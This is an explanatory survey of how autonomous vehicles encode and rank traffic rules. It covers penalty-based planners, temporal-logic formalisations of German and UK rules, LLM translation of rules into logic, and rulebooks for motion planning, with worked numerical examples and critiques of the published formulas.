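| 2 | Drive from 7 to 9 at 45 mph | 15 mph | 10 | 3 for speeding |
| 3 | Drive from 9 to 10 at 85 mph | 25 mph | 5 | 3 for speeding |
| Total | | | 30 | 15 |

In non-emergency mode, the car goes the other way round and breaks no rule:

| Step | Action | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive from 6 to 11 at 15 mph | 15 | 0 |
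| 1 | Drive from 11 to 12 at 65 mph | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | Drive from 12 to 14 at 15 mph | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | Stop at 14 for the school bus | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Drive from 14 to 13 at 25 mph | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | Drive from 13 to 10 at 15 mph | 15 | 0 |
| Total | | 67 | 0 |

The car incurs no penalty for driving 65 mph from 11 to 12. The policy tolerates up to 10 mph over the limit there, so the limit must be at least 55 mph. Stopping for the bus adds only 2 units of time to the trip. Most of the time difference comes from the slow roads, since the compliant car spends 15 units on each.

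The two plans are extremes, and we can work out others between them from the limits and time bands in the example. If the car entered the "Do not enter" road but otherwise kept to the speed limits, it would take 55 units and incur 3 points. If it also drove the last road at 85 mph, it would take 45 units and incur 6 points. A human driver in a hurry might well prefer either of these plans, but neither mode would select them, because one minimizes time regardless of the penalty and the other minimizes the penalty regardless of the delay.

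A weighted sum of time and penalty could select them. If each penalty point counted as three units of time, the totals for the four plans, in order of increasing penalty, would be 67, 64, 63 and 75. The car would choose the plan with the lowest total, which has 6 penalty points. Someone would have to justify that weight, whereas a strict priority order doesn't need one.

Tummala and Inclezan sketch another option: the controller sets a maximum time, and the solver minimises penalties within it. With a maximum of 60 units, the fully compliant plan would be too slow, but the 3-point plan would be fast enough. This seems closer to how people behave when they have a deadline, and the controller only has to specify that deadline.

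### Protecting pedestrians and schoolchildren

On the original scale, driving past pedestrians carries a 3-point penalty, the same as entering a "Do not enter" road. Since time comes first in an emergency, the car would drive through a crossing full of people to save the 2 units of time that a stop takes.

Tummala and Inclezan therefore treat the pedestrian and school bus rules separately. They give each a much higher penalty, for instance 50 points, mark that value as high, and add a hard constraint that excludes every plan containing a high penalty. The penalty could be 4 or 4,000 points with the same result, because the constraint excludes any plan that incurs it before the plan's points are added up.

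When every option harms someone, as in the trolley problem, Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment about choosing between two harmful outcomes, the controller can replace the hard constraint with a soft one at priority 3, above both time and ordinary penalties. The solver then minimises harm before anything else. If both rules carry 50 points, it minimises the number of violations. A crossing with one pedestrian counts the same as a crossing with ten, because the program records only whether pedestrians are crossing at a location.

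A real trolley case can hardly occur in the toy city, because the car can stop instantly anywhere and stopping satisfies both rules. The softened constraint would matter only if people kept crossing until the solver ran out of steps for the trip.

The constraint also protects people only from violations of these two rules. Running a red light and driving at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone can both kill people in a city with other traffic. Each still carries a penalty of 3 ordinary points, and an emergency car will do either if it saves time.

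### What the experiments measured

Tummala and Inclezan compared their program with the 2023 framework on 14 scenarios in the Rooms Domain and 13 in the Traffic Norms Domain. The Rooms Domain has nine rooms with doors, keys, a badge and hazards such as fires. Under its rules, for example, the agent may use its badge at most three times and normally has to stay out of a burning room. Each reported running time is an average over ten runs on an Intel Core i5 computer.

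| Program | Rooms Domain | Traffic Norms Domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | 2.3 to 3.4 s | 0.6 to 1.8 s |
| With penalties | 0.2 to 0.4 s | 3.6 to 18.6 s |
| With penalties, improved version | – | 2.6 to 6.0 s |

In the Rooms Domain, the new program was roughly five to twenty times as fast as the old one, and its plans were the same length in every scenario. Tummala and Inclezan say it was faster because adding up penalties takes less computation than calculating the percentage of permitted actions.

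The traffic scenarios took longer to solve because the solver has to choose a speed for every road as well as a route. The first ten scenarios offered six speeds and the last three offered eleven. For a single route of five roads, that raises the number of speed combinations from 6^5 = 7,776 to 11^5 = 161,051. The solver doesn't try every combination, but most runs with eleven speeds still took 17 to 19 seconds. In the first scenario, the non-emergency time rose from 3.9 seconds with six speeds to 10.0 with eight. The older program was faster partly because it stopped searching sooner, after 2 to 6 rounds of optimisation compared with 3 to 16 for the new one.

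The improved version skips rules about physically impossible actions. It helped most in the largest scenarios, and in one case it cut the time from 18.6 seconds to 5.5. At 25 mph, a car covers about 30 metres in 2.6 seconds and 67 metres in 6. That delay may be acceptable for choosing a route before setting off, but the same program also decides whether to stop for pedestrians.

Tummala and Inclezan use "higher-quality" to mean plans with more sensible speeds and fewer dangers to people. Their evidence is plan lengths and examples. They do not score quality separately or ask anyone to rate the plans. In six of the 13 traffic scenarios, the new emergency plan was longer than the Risky plan because, they explain, their agent stops for pedestrians and school buses while the Risky agent drives on. The older framework could also choose absurdly high or low speeds, since speed did not affect plan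 length.

One result is hard to reconcile with the description of the agents. In the last traffic scenario, the older Normal agent needed nine actions, while the new non-emergency agent needed six. The Normal agent looks for the shortest plan that breaks no rule, so it should have found the six-action plan if that plan was compliant. If it was not, the new agent should have chosen the nine-action plan, which had no penalties. The two programs must have differed in what they counted as a violation or in how they limited the search, but Tummala and Inclezan do not discuss the difference.

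### What the scores reward

In emergency mode, saving one unit of time outweighs any number of ordinary penalty points for breaking rules. Stopping at a stop sign takes 2 units, so the car would roll through every stop sign on its way.

As a remedy, Tummala had considered in the 2023 proposal disabling the agent automatically once its penalty exceeded a maximum. Switching off a car during an emergency trip could be dangerous, but the planner could apply the same limit in advance by rejecting any plan with more than, say, 10 points. This would have ruled out the 15-point plan to location 10. The later framework has no such limit.

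Penalties still matter in emergency mode because the time bands are coarse and many plans tie for the shortest time. But the penalty bands are coarse too. Any speed 20 mph or more over the limit incurs 3 penalty points, and any speed above 55 mph counts as 5 units of time. On the road from 8 to 7, where the limit is 45 mph, the car would therefore score the same at 65 mph as at the 85 mph in the published plan, even though it has about 70 per cent more kinetic energy at 85. Tummala and Inclezan present their penalties as rising with the amount of speeding, but this holds only up to 20 mph over the limit.

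On slow roads, the time bands bring back the fault that the framework was supposed to correct. Tummala and Inclezan expect a non-emergency car to drive close to the speed limit because travel time now counts. On a 45 mph road, driving at 45 takes 10 units and driving at 25 takes 15, so the faster speed saves time. But on a 25 mph road, driving at 5 and driving at 25 both take 15 units, and neither incurs a penalty. The published non-emergency plan uses 25 mph on one such road, although the scoring doesn't require it. Calculating time as distance divided by speed would fix this, but every road would need a length.

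In the published emergency plans, the car drives at 45 mph on roads with a 15 mph limit, although 65 mph would take 5 units instead of 10 and incur the same 3 points. Driving at 65 mph on two of these roads would cut the trip to location 10 from 30 units to 20. Tummala and Inclezan state that their program always finds the optimal plan if the policy is consistent and unambiguous, so the program presumably contains some restriction on the car's speed on these roads that they do not explain.

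The fifth traffic scenario is meant to show that the car protects people even in an emergency. The car has to get from location 6 to location 4 by way of location 5, where pedestrians will be crossing at step 1. The older Risky agent drives to 5 at 65 mph and continues without stopping. The new agent drives to 5 at 85 mph, stops for the pedestrians at step 1, and then drives to 4 at 45 mph. It takes 17 units and incurs 6 points for speeding, but no high penalty because it stops.

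A real car could not carry out this plan safely. In the program, the car arrives at the crossing at full speed and is stationary at the next step. A real car braking hard, at 7 m/s², from 85 mph (38 m/s) needs 38²/(2 × 7), or about 103 metres, to stop, not counting reaction time. From the legal 25 mph, it needs about 9 metres. The pedestrian rule checks only whether the car stops once it is at the crossing. The speeding rule covers the approach, but an emergency car will break it and accept the 3-point penalty.

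The scenario does support the narrower claim that, given a correct model of the situation, the solver satisfies the hard constraint even when time has top priority. For that to make the car safe, the model would need to include braking distances, or at least a rule that limits the car's speed on the way to an occupied crossing. Engineers who build planners for real cars usually calculate directly with positions, speeds and accelerations, and some of them use a *rulebook*, a set of driving rules with a priority order.

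Tummala and Inclezan chose the three-point scale for illustration and want specialists in ethics and traffic regulation to set the real values. Better values would still not change the priority order or require the car to have room to brake.

### Using penalties to explain a choice

In July 2026, Merhout and Inclezan also used the penalties to explain what an agent has done. They draw on social science research suggesting that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Their program gives a *contrastive explanation*, which describes what would have gone wrong if the agent had acted differently.

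They tested it on an agent that draws up nurses' shift schedules under twenty policies. Understaffing a shift adds a penalty of 5 points plus one per missing nurse, and ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. A user picks a question from a template, such as why the nurse Zelda has 3 February off. The program adds a constraint that prohibits that day off and runs the solver again. The best schedule now has a 3-point penalty, because Zelda prefers her days off to start on a Saturday. The program looks up the English text of the broken policy and reports that the schedule would have violated this policy without the day off.

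The program can also give an explanation that its search doesn't support. When asked why a nurse called Howard does not have the day shift on 8 February, the program stops the solver's unfinished search after five seconds without a new result and uses the latest schedule found. In that schedule, another nurse, Yanni, has to work a night shift against her preference. Yet according to the explanation, every possible schedule would violate some policy, which an unfinished search can't establish. The explanation ends with a note that other schedules might break different policies, but this doesn't correct the error.

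Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said each explanation made sense straight away. Most of the others had to reread it, and one person said the explanation about Zelda made no sense. On a scale from 1 to 5, eleven people rated their understanding of the Zelda explanation at 4 or 5, and ten did so for Howard. Three wanted more information about Zelda, and five wanted more about Howard. The survey measured how well people felt they understood the explanations, not whether they could predict what the agent would do next. With 12 participants and no alternative explanations for comparison, it can give only a first impression.

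The survey also wasn't about driving. Merhout and Inclezan mention self-driving cars as a motivation and say in one sentence that they tried the framework on a planning domain, but they give no results. The framework seems straightforward to apply to the trip to location 10 in non-emergency mode. If a passenger asked why the car had not taken the road from 6 to 8, the program would force the car onto that road, find a 3-point penalty and name the "Do not enter" sign.

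To explain a choice made in emergency mode, the program would have to compare both the times and the penalties of the chosen plan and the alternative. It now looks only for penalties, so if the passenger asked why the car had not gone through 11, it would not find the real reason, which is that the route through 11 takes longer. It might give speeding on that route as the reason, although the chosen route also involves speeding. Even if the program compared times and penalties, it could not explain why the car drove from 8 to 7 at 85 mph rather than 65, because the two plans would have identical scores.

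## How are real traffic laws turned into formulas?

In Tummala and Inclezan's toy city, the car is at location 6 at one step and location 5 at the next, and the program doesn't represent the road in between. So it can't describe a car that is 35 metres behind another one and needs 40 metres to be safe. Many real traffic rules concern such distances, or speeds and waiting times.

Dividing the road into smaller cells only partly solves this. Wang, Xu and Ji (2024), in *Traffic Scenario Logic*, argue that a grid can be too fine and too coarse at once, since a row of empty cells usually means only that the road is clear, while the order of two cars in the same cell isn't recorded. Numbered time steps are awkward too. Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, discuss an earlier set of junction rules that ran on an ASP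 solver and included time as an extra argument in each formula. They found order and duration harder to express this way than in temporal logic, which has operators for both.

### Three temporal logics

A program checks a temporal-logic formula against a *trace*, which is the sequence of states in a recorded or planned drive. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (⟹), the formulas in this section use these operators:

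| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | globally | φ holds now and at every later moment |
| F φ | finally | φ holds now or at some later moment |
| X φ | next | φ holds at the next step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ happens eventually, and φ holds until then |
| O φ | once | φ holds now or held at some earlier moment |
| P φ | previously | φ held at the previous step |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ held at some point, and φ has held ever since |

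*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) can express the order of events but not how long they last. "The car must not enter the junction until it has stopped" becomes (¬enter) U stopped, but LTL can't directly require the stop to last three seconds. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) adds time intervals to the operators, so G_[0,3] stopped means that the car stays stopped for the next three seconds. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) also has time intervals, but it works on continuous measurements such as speed and distance, whereas MTL works on statements that are simply true or false. An STL formula can therefore be used to calculate by how much a car meets or breaks a rule, as well as whether it complies.

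### From statute to formula

Traffic law is often vague for a good reason. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, explain that courts have to be able to judge cases with little evidence. A self-driving car records its surroundings, so its rules can be much more precise. They propose four steps for getting there:

1. Collect everything that bears on the rule: the German road traffic regulations (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice.
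2. Combine it into a precise sentence in ordinary language, including when the rule applies. Lawyers can review this sentence without knowing any logic.
3. Define the predicates, the true-or-false conditions that the sentence needs, such as "is in the same lane".
4. Combine the predicates into a temporal-logic formula.

One paragraph of law can produce several rules. Section 4(1) of the StVO, for example, covers both the distance to the car ahead and unnecessary braking.

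The 2020 paper presents nine rules for German motorways. They cover safe distance, unnecessary braking, speed limits, impeding traffic, stopping, driving faster than traffic to the left, U-turns and reversing, leaving a lane for emergency vehicles, and making room for cars joining the motorway. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) adds five rules for junctions, covering stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to traffic from the right, priority signs and left turns.

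Someone also has to put numbers on the vague terms. These are some of the values in the two papers:

| Term | Value used |
|---|---|
| Abrupt braking | More than 2 m/s² |
| Impeding traffic | At least 54 km/h below the speed the car could drive |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Stopping at a stop sign | Standing for 3 seconds within 1 metre of the line |
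| Not endangering a car with priority | Among other things, leaving the shared area at least 1 second before it arrives, or entering at least 0.5 seconds after it has left |

Both papers call these values "user-defined", so another user could choose different ones. Courts have occasionally supplied a number. The StVO requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster, and Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found a ruling that set the difference at 10 km/h for trucks. Lacking a better figure, they used it for passenger cars too.

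Court decisions can also change the logic of a rule. Earlier researchers had defined overtaking as changing lanes, passing a car and moving back. German courts treat passing alone as overtaking, so Esterle and colleagues removed the lane changes from the definition.

### The safe-distance rule in full

Section 4(1) requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. A driver can't do much about a car that squeezes into the gap, so Maierhofer and colleagues allow a grace period. This is their formula, where "ego" is the self-driving car and "o" is another vehicle:

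```
G( in_same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front_of(ego, o)
   ∧ ¬O_[0,tc]( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(o, ego)) )
   ⟹ keeps_safe_distance_prec(ego, o) )
```

The middle line is the grace period. The expression in brackets is true only at the moment a cut-in starts, when the other vehicle is cutting in but was not doing so at the previous step. O_[0,tc] is true if such a moment occurred in the last *tc* seconds, which the paper sets to 3. If one did, the rule doesn't apply yet. Otherwise, the car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane.

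Each predicate has its own definition. The other vehicle is cutting in, for instance, if it occupies more than one lane, one of them is the car's lane, and it is pointing towards that lane. The car keeps a safe distance if the gap between the bumpers is larger than

```
d_safe = v_ego² / (2·a_ego)  −  v_o² / (2·a_o)  +  v_ego·t_d
```

where v is speed, a is the hardest braking each vehicle can manage, and t_d is the car's reaction time. The formula is the car's stopping distance, including the distance it covers while reacting, minus the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead.

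Suppose the car is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a vehicle at 20 m/s. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, as in the paper. The safe distance is 56.25 − 25 + 9 = 40.25 metres. With a reaction time of 1 second, which Esterle and colleagues use, it would be 61.25 metres. If both vehicles were driving at 30 m/s, it would be 9 metres with the 0.3-second reaction time.

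Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the car. This matters because the formula compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car at 30 m/s can brake at 10 m/s², while a heavy truck ahead at 20 m/s can brake at only 2 m/s². The truck needs 100 metres to stop and the car needs 45, so the formula gives a negative safe distance. But while both brake, the car would gain more than 6 metres on the truck before slowing to the truck's speed, so it would hit the truck if it started 5 metres behind. The formula still works for a faster car behind a slower one if both can brake equally hard, as in the earlier example.

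Now suppose the car is driving at 30 m/s when another vehicle, at a steady 25 m/s, cuts in 20 metres ahead at second 1. The car brakes gently:

| Time | Car's speed | Gap | Safe distance | Margin | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 25 m | – | – | No, other lane |
| 1 s | 30 m/s | 20 m | 26.2 m | −6.2 m | No, cut-in starts |
| 2 s | 28 m/s | 16 m | 18.3 m | −2.3 m | No, grace period |
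| 3 s | 26 m/s | 14 m | 11.0 m | +3.0 m | No, grace period |
| 4 s | 24 m/s | 14 m | 4.1 m | +9.9 m | No, grace period |
| 5 s | 24 m/s | 15 m | 4.1 m | +10.9 m | Yes, and the car complies |

The car obeys the rule throughout, but the formula doesn't require it to brake during the grace period. If the car had stayed at 30 m/s, it would have hit the other vehicle at second 5 and broken the rule only in the last second before the crash.

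A monitor that checked once per second would miss even that violation. At second 4 the grace period still applies. At second 5 the bumpers touch, so the other vehicle no longer counts as in front and the rule doesn't apply. Manas and Paschke used one-second intervals in their own tests, although their monitor allows shorter ones.

### Robustness

The table also shows how to calculate *robustness*, which measures how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula in signal temporal logic. For a simple inequality such as "gap > safe distance", robustness is the left side minus the right, which is the margin in the table. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest value over the period, and F takes the largest.

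Without a grace period, the rule is G(gap > safe distance), and its robustness from second 1 to second 5 is the smallest of the five margins, −6.2 metres. The negative sign means that the car broke the rule. At the worst moment, its gap was 6.2 metres shorter than the safe distance. With the grace period, only the last row counts, so the robustness is +10.9 metres.

A planner that has to break a rule can use this number to choose a smaller violation over a larger one. Esterle and colleagues mention this as a possible advantage of STL, and Manas and Paschke suggest STL for combining rules with neural networks. But the number depends only on the worst moment, so a car that is 6 metres too close for an instant gets the same number as one that is 6 metres too close for a minute. If a formula joins a distance rule and a speed rule with "and", calculating the number also means comparing metres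 with metres per second, so the two have to be scaled first.

### What human drivers revealed about the formulas

Maierhofer and colleagues checked recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways against eight of their nine rules. They left out the rule about cars joining the motorway because the recordings contained no access ramps. About 63 per cent of vehicles obeyed the safe-distance rule and 78 per cent obeyed the speed rule, but only 37 per cent obeyed all eight.

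Low compliance can mean that people drive badly or that a formula is stricter than the law. For safe distance, bad driving seems more likely, because more than a third of vehicles failed even though the formula assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s², which is generous to a human driver. The speed result is harder to interpret because the formula allows no tolerance, while the toy city's policy allows at least 5 mph over the limit.

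Every vehicle followed the rules on stopping, reversing and the emergency lane, but only because none of those situations came up in the recordings. These scores show that the formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but not that they would detect a car reversing on the motorway.

Esterle and colleagues used recordings of German and Chinese traffic partly to debug their predicates. They reason that if nearly everyone breaks a rule, the formula is probably wrong. They found unsafe following distances about 8 per cent of the time in the German data and 4 per cent in the Chinese data. These rates were much higher than an earlier study had found, which they attribute to that study leaving out reaction time.

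### Junctions

The rules for junctions are more complicated because the car has to work out who has priority. Maierhofer and colleagues give each vehicle a number based on the sign it faces: 1 for a stop sign, 2 for a give-way sign, 3 for no sign, and 4 or 5 for a priority road, depending on which way the vehicle is turning. The vehicle with the higher number goes first. If the numbers are equal and no traffic light is working, the vehicle on the right has priority.

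The stop-sign rule combines operators that look forwards and backwards:

```
G( passing_stop_line(ego) ∧ at_traffic_sign(ego, stop) ∧ ¬relevant_traffic_light(ego)
   ⟹ O( G_[0,3]( stop_line_in_front(ego) ∧ in_standstill(ego) ) ) )
```

Before the car crosses the line, it must have stood in front of a stop line for three seconds. The formula doesn't specify which stop line, so on a longer drive, a stop at one junction would satisfy the rule at all later ones. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each scenario contains a single junction. They suggest that a real car could update the scenario frequently. The car would then also have to clear its record of earlier stops.

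About 90 per cent of recorded drivers followed this rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so the rate among those who did must have been lower. Drivers who broke the rule typically rolled slowly over the line, or stopped on it or just beyond it.

The five rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, rail vehicles and signals from police officers, and they assume that the car can see the whole junction. But they cover a major source of accidents. In Germany in 2019, wrong priority decisions caused 17.6 per cent of car accidents, and another 18.9 per cent happened during turning, reversing, joining traffic and similar manoeuvres.

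### Writing exceptions into a formula

In AOPL, the policy language of the toy city, an exception can be a separate rule that overrides the first. Temporal logic has no "normally", so the exception has to go inside the formula. Esterle and colleagues split each rule into a premise and a conclusion and add "not" plus the exception to the premise. The ban on passing on the right has this premise:

```
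¬diverging_lane ∧ ¬acceleration_lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built_up ∨ motorway)
```

If all these conditions hold, the car must not move from behind another vehicle to its right and then in front of it. It may do so in an acceleration lane, in dense traffic, or in a built-up area off the motorway. This method makes every exception visible, but adding one requires editing the rule. Terms such as "dense" also need definitions. Esterle and colleagues found no usable official figure, so they defined it as at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres.

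The same analysis exposed a gap in the law. Traffic already on a motorway has priority over traffic joining it, but when a lane ends, drivers must let each other in one by one (the zip rule). The StVO doesn't make either rule an exception to the other, and courts often divide the blame after a crash. Esterle and colleagues formalised the zip rule, left the priority rule for later, and called for a change to the regulations.

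Manas and Paschke put the exception in the conclusion instead. In their example, a car waiting at a red light has to make way for an ambulance behind it:

```
G( at_intersection(ego) ∧ at_traffic_light(ego, red) ⟹
   ( in_front(stopLine, ego) ∧ stop(ego) )
   ∨ ( in_behind(priorityVehicle, ego) ∧ cross_stopLine(ego) ) )
```

They tested it on a modified simulation scenario in which the car crosses the line to let the ambulance through. They also created a version in which the car stays put, which they counted as a violation. But the formula as printed accepts both versions, because a stationary car satisfies the part before the "or". In AOPL's terms, the formula contains a dispensation from stopping, whereas Manas and Paschke wanted an obligation to move. Expressing that obligation would take a second formula, with the ambulance in the premise and crossing the line as the conclusion.

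Their monitor took about 2.7 seconds per rule on average. They concede that this may be too slow for a moving car and suggest running the check only when an emergency vehicle or a pedestrian is present.

### Space, and a rule that pedestrians can break

The UK Highway Code has fourteen rules on road junctions. Rule 170 tells drivers to watch out for people crossing and to wait for a safe gap before entering. Schwammberger and Vaz Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, start from an earlier LTL version of it, here with shortened names:

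```
G( watch ∧ ¬cross ∧ safe_gap ⟹ (safe_gap ∧ ¬cross) U enter )
```

They object that "safe gap" is only a name here and contains nothing about space. The formula also has a more basic problem. If the car sees a gap and a pedestrian then steps out before the car has moved, the formula is false even if the car waits, because it requires the gap to last until the car enters. If there is no gap, the premise is false, so the formula lets the car drive in. A companion formula makes the car give way to people who are already crossing, but neither formula stops it from pulling out in front of a lorry.

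Schwammberger and Vaz Alves want to describe the gap itself, using a logic whose formulas describe stretches of road. *re(E)* is the space that car E occupies, *cl(E)* is space it plans to use, *free* is empty road, and *cs* is part of a crossing. A "chop" operator (⌢) joins neighbouring stretches. This formula means that a crossing lies ahead of car E, with less than a distance d of free road in between:

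```
⟨ re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ length < d ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ cs ⟩
```

The extended logic also covers traffic signs, human drivers and pedestrians, and is used for three of the fourteen rules. The underlying map has no pavements, so the logic can't represent a pedestrian approaching the road. A pedestrian who is crossing or about to cross is represented as a fixed object that blocks the whole width of the road.

Wang and colleagues record only whether one vehicle is ahead of, level with or behind another. A new step begins when one of these relations changes or a vehicle changes lane. The logic works with standard digital road maps and runs on an ASP-based solver, so it is closer to Tummala and Inclezan's work than the German formulas are. It excludes pedestrians and doesn't record how long a step lasts, so it couldn't express a three-second stop. It is still sufficient for its main purpose of generating test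 scenarios.

### Checking the formulas themselves

A formula can look reasonable and still permit the wrong behaviour, as the ambulance and Highway Code examples show. In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) translate Chinese traffic rules into MTL and then verify the result by combining equivalence checking with model checking. Equivalence checking establishes whether two formal descriptions always give the same verdict. Model checking searches the possible behaviours of a model for one that breaks a required property. They have also used the resulting rules to detect violations in driving simulations.

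This adds a step that the German method largely leaves to lawyers and test drives. A model checker could presumably find a case in which a car enters a junction without a gap if someone has separately specified that this must never happen, but it can't find a requirement that nobody thought of. Equivalence checking has a similar limit, since two formulas can be equivalent and both misstate the law.

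### Translation by language models

Writing these formulas by hand requires knowledge of both traffic law and logic, so researchers have tried to use language models for part of the work. An early system, *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024), prompts a model with a list of permitted operators and two worked examples, each with the reasoning written out. The model splits a new rule into parts, translates each part and combines them into an MTL formula, which a person can correct. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) gives the system's accuracy as 72.91 per cent with GPT-4.

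Even the worked examples show how hard it is to judge a translation. One of them concerns a car that must signal for *t* seconds before overtaking:

```
G( overtake(ego, other) ⟹ P_[0,t] turn_signal(ego) )
```

In *TR2MTL*, P means that something was true at least once during the interval, so a single blink of the indicator would satisfy the formula. The English sentence, however, seems to require signalling for the whole period.

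The most recent accuracy figures come from Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*. They used GPT-4.1 to translate twenty rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. All twenty come from German court decisions about a single road marking, the solid white line. The researchers kept the original legal phrasing, ambiguities included, and compared three methods:

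| Input and prompt | Correct rules |
|---|---|
| Ordinary language, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Simplified "Logical English", with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Ordinary language, with a four-stage prompt and no examples | 15 of 20 (75%) |

In the four-stage method, the model first identifies who must do what and under which conditions, including unstated facts the rule depends on. It then describes the scene in plain language, maps the description to logical conditions, and outputs the code with a short explanation. For a ban on overtaking across a solid line, the model must infer that the line separates opposing traffic and that overtaking normally involves changing lanes. Its code must ban only overtaking that uses the oncoming lane, since overtaking within one's own lane remains legal.

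Zin and colleagues report that the other two methods were less reliable at recovering implied causes, handling exceptions, and distinguishing duties, bans and permissions. They add that language models often produce code with faulty syntax or missing conditions unless a person simplifies the rule first. In this test, though, the simplified Logical English version scored one rule lower than ordinary language.

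A difference of three or four rules out of twenty is small, and rules about one road marking are a narrow sample. GPT-4.1 was well behind the strongest models when the paper appeared, so newer models may do better. The 75 per cent isn't comparable with TR2MTL's 73 per cent, because the rules and the target languages differ.

A correct translation may also be unusable in a car if it contains a predicate that the model invented. The models could choose from sixty existing predicates and could also invent others. An invented predicate has no function that calculates it from sensor data, so someone still has to write one. Zin and colleagues leave the handling of invented predicates to future work.

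### MakSafe

*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the problem of checking a trace at regular intervals. Its program calculates the whole stretch of road a vehicle will cover over the next few seconds. It divides the future at *actions*, such as entering a new lane, builds a tree with one branch for each choice the car has, and gives each branch its own verdict.

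One example rule requires the car to be more than two seconds from a collision with any vehicle in front. The car is driving at 5 m/s and is about to reach a fork. Each lane has a vehicle 5.5 metres ahead, measured bumper to bumper, with the left one driving at 5 m/s and the right one at 2 m/s. On the left, the gap stays the same and the car is safe. On the right, the car closes the gap at 3 m/s and would hit the other vehicle after about 1.8 seconds, so that branch breaks the rule. If the car slows to 2 m/s before the fork, it no longer reaches either lane within two seconds, and the program reports no violation.

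With 10 to 50 surrounding vehicles and forecasts of two or six seconds, such a check took at most about 23 to 61 microseconds. Manas and Paschke's check took 2.7 seconds, tens of thousands of times longer, but it used a different rule and program. In the speed test, the car never reached a fork within the forecast, so the timings don't include following several branches for the car itself.

The verdicts also depend on a simple forecast in which every other vehicle keeps its current acceleration. If two cars drive at 30 m/s one metre apart, the forecast contains no collision, so the car behind passes the two-second rule. The German safe-distance formula would require at least 9 metres, because the vehicle in front might brake. MakSafe's building blocks could probably express that rule too, but Labzhaniia and colleagues test only the two-second safety rule, which they don't derive from any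 traffic law.

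## How can a motion planner be made to respect ranked rules?

Tummala and Inclezan add up ordinary penalties on a single level, so three minor cases of speeding count as much as running one red light. A rulebook, which ranks rules by priority, can instead put every rule on its own level. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced rulebooks. The team worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, and used rulebooks to specify how the company's cars should behave.

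### How a rulebook compares drives

Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible drive a score of zero or more. The score is zero if the drive follows the rule, and higher for worse violations. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess, rather than simply scoring 1 for any speeding. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking still lowers the score when the car can no longer avoid a crash.

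If every rule has its own rank, the planner compares two drives on the highest-ranked rule first. The drive with the lower score wins, and the other rules don't matter. Only if the scores are equal does the planner move down to the next rule. This is a *lexicographic* order, because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary. (An ASP program could do the same by giving each soft constraint its own priority number.)

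Suppose a van is parked at the kerb and a cyclist has stopped next to it. The car can wait for the cyclist to ride on, cross the centre line to pass with plenty of room, or stay in its lane and squeeze past. The oncoming lane is empty. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Rule, highest rank first | Wait | Cross the centre line | Squeeze past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit nobody (energy transferred) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
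| Keep 1.5 m from cyclists (metres short) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Avoid being held up (seconds lost) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane (seconds over the line) | 0 | 4 | 0 |

All three paths tie on the first rule. The second rule eliminates squeezing past, and the third eliminates waiting, so the car crosses the centre line. If the last two rules swapped places, the car would wait, even if the cyclist stood there for an hour.

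### Why not add up the violations?

A planner that minimises a weighted sum can choose differently. Suppose each metre of missing clearance adds 10 penalty points, each second over the line adds 3, and each second of delay adds 1. Squeezing past the cyclist then totals 9 points, crossing the line 12 and waiting 40. The car squeezes past because that total is the lowest, although clearance has the largest weight.

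Raising the weight on clearance to 20 fixes this case, because squeezing past now carries a penalty of 18 points. But if the obstacle were longer and the car had to spend 7 seconds over the line, crossing would carry a penalty of 21 points and the car would squeeze past again. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) describe weighting as the most common way to set priorities in motion planning, but object that good weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret.

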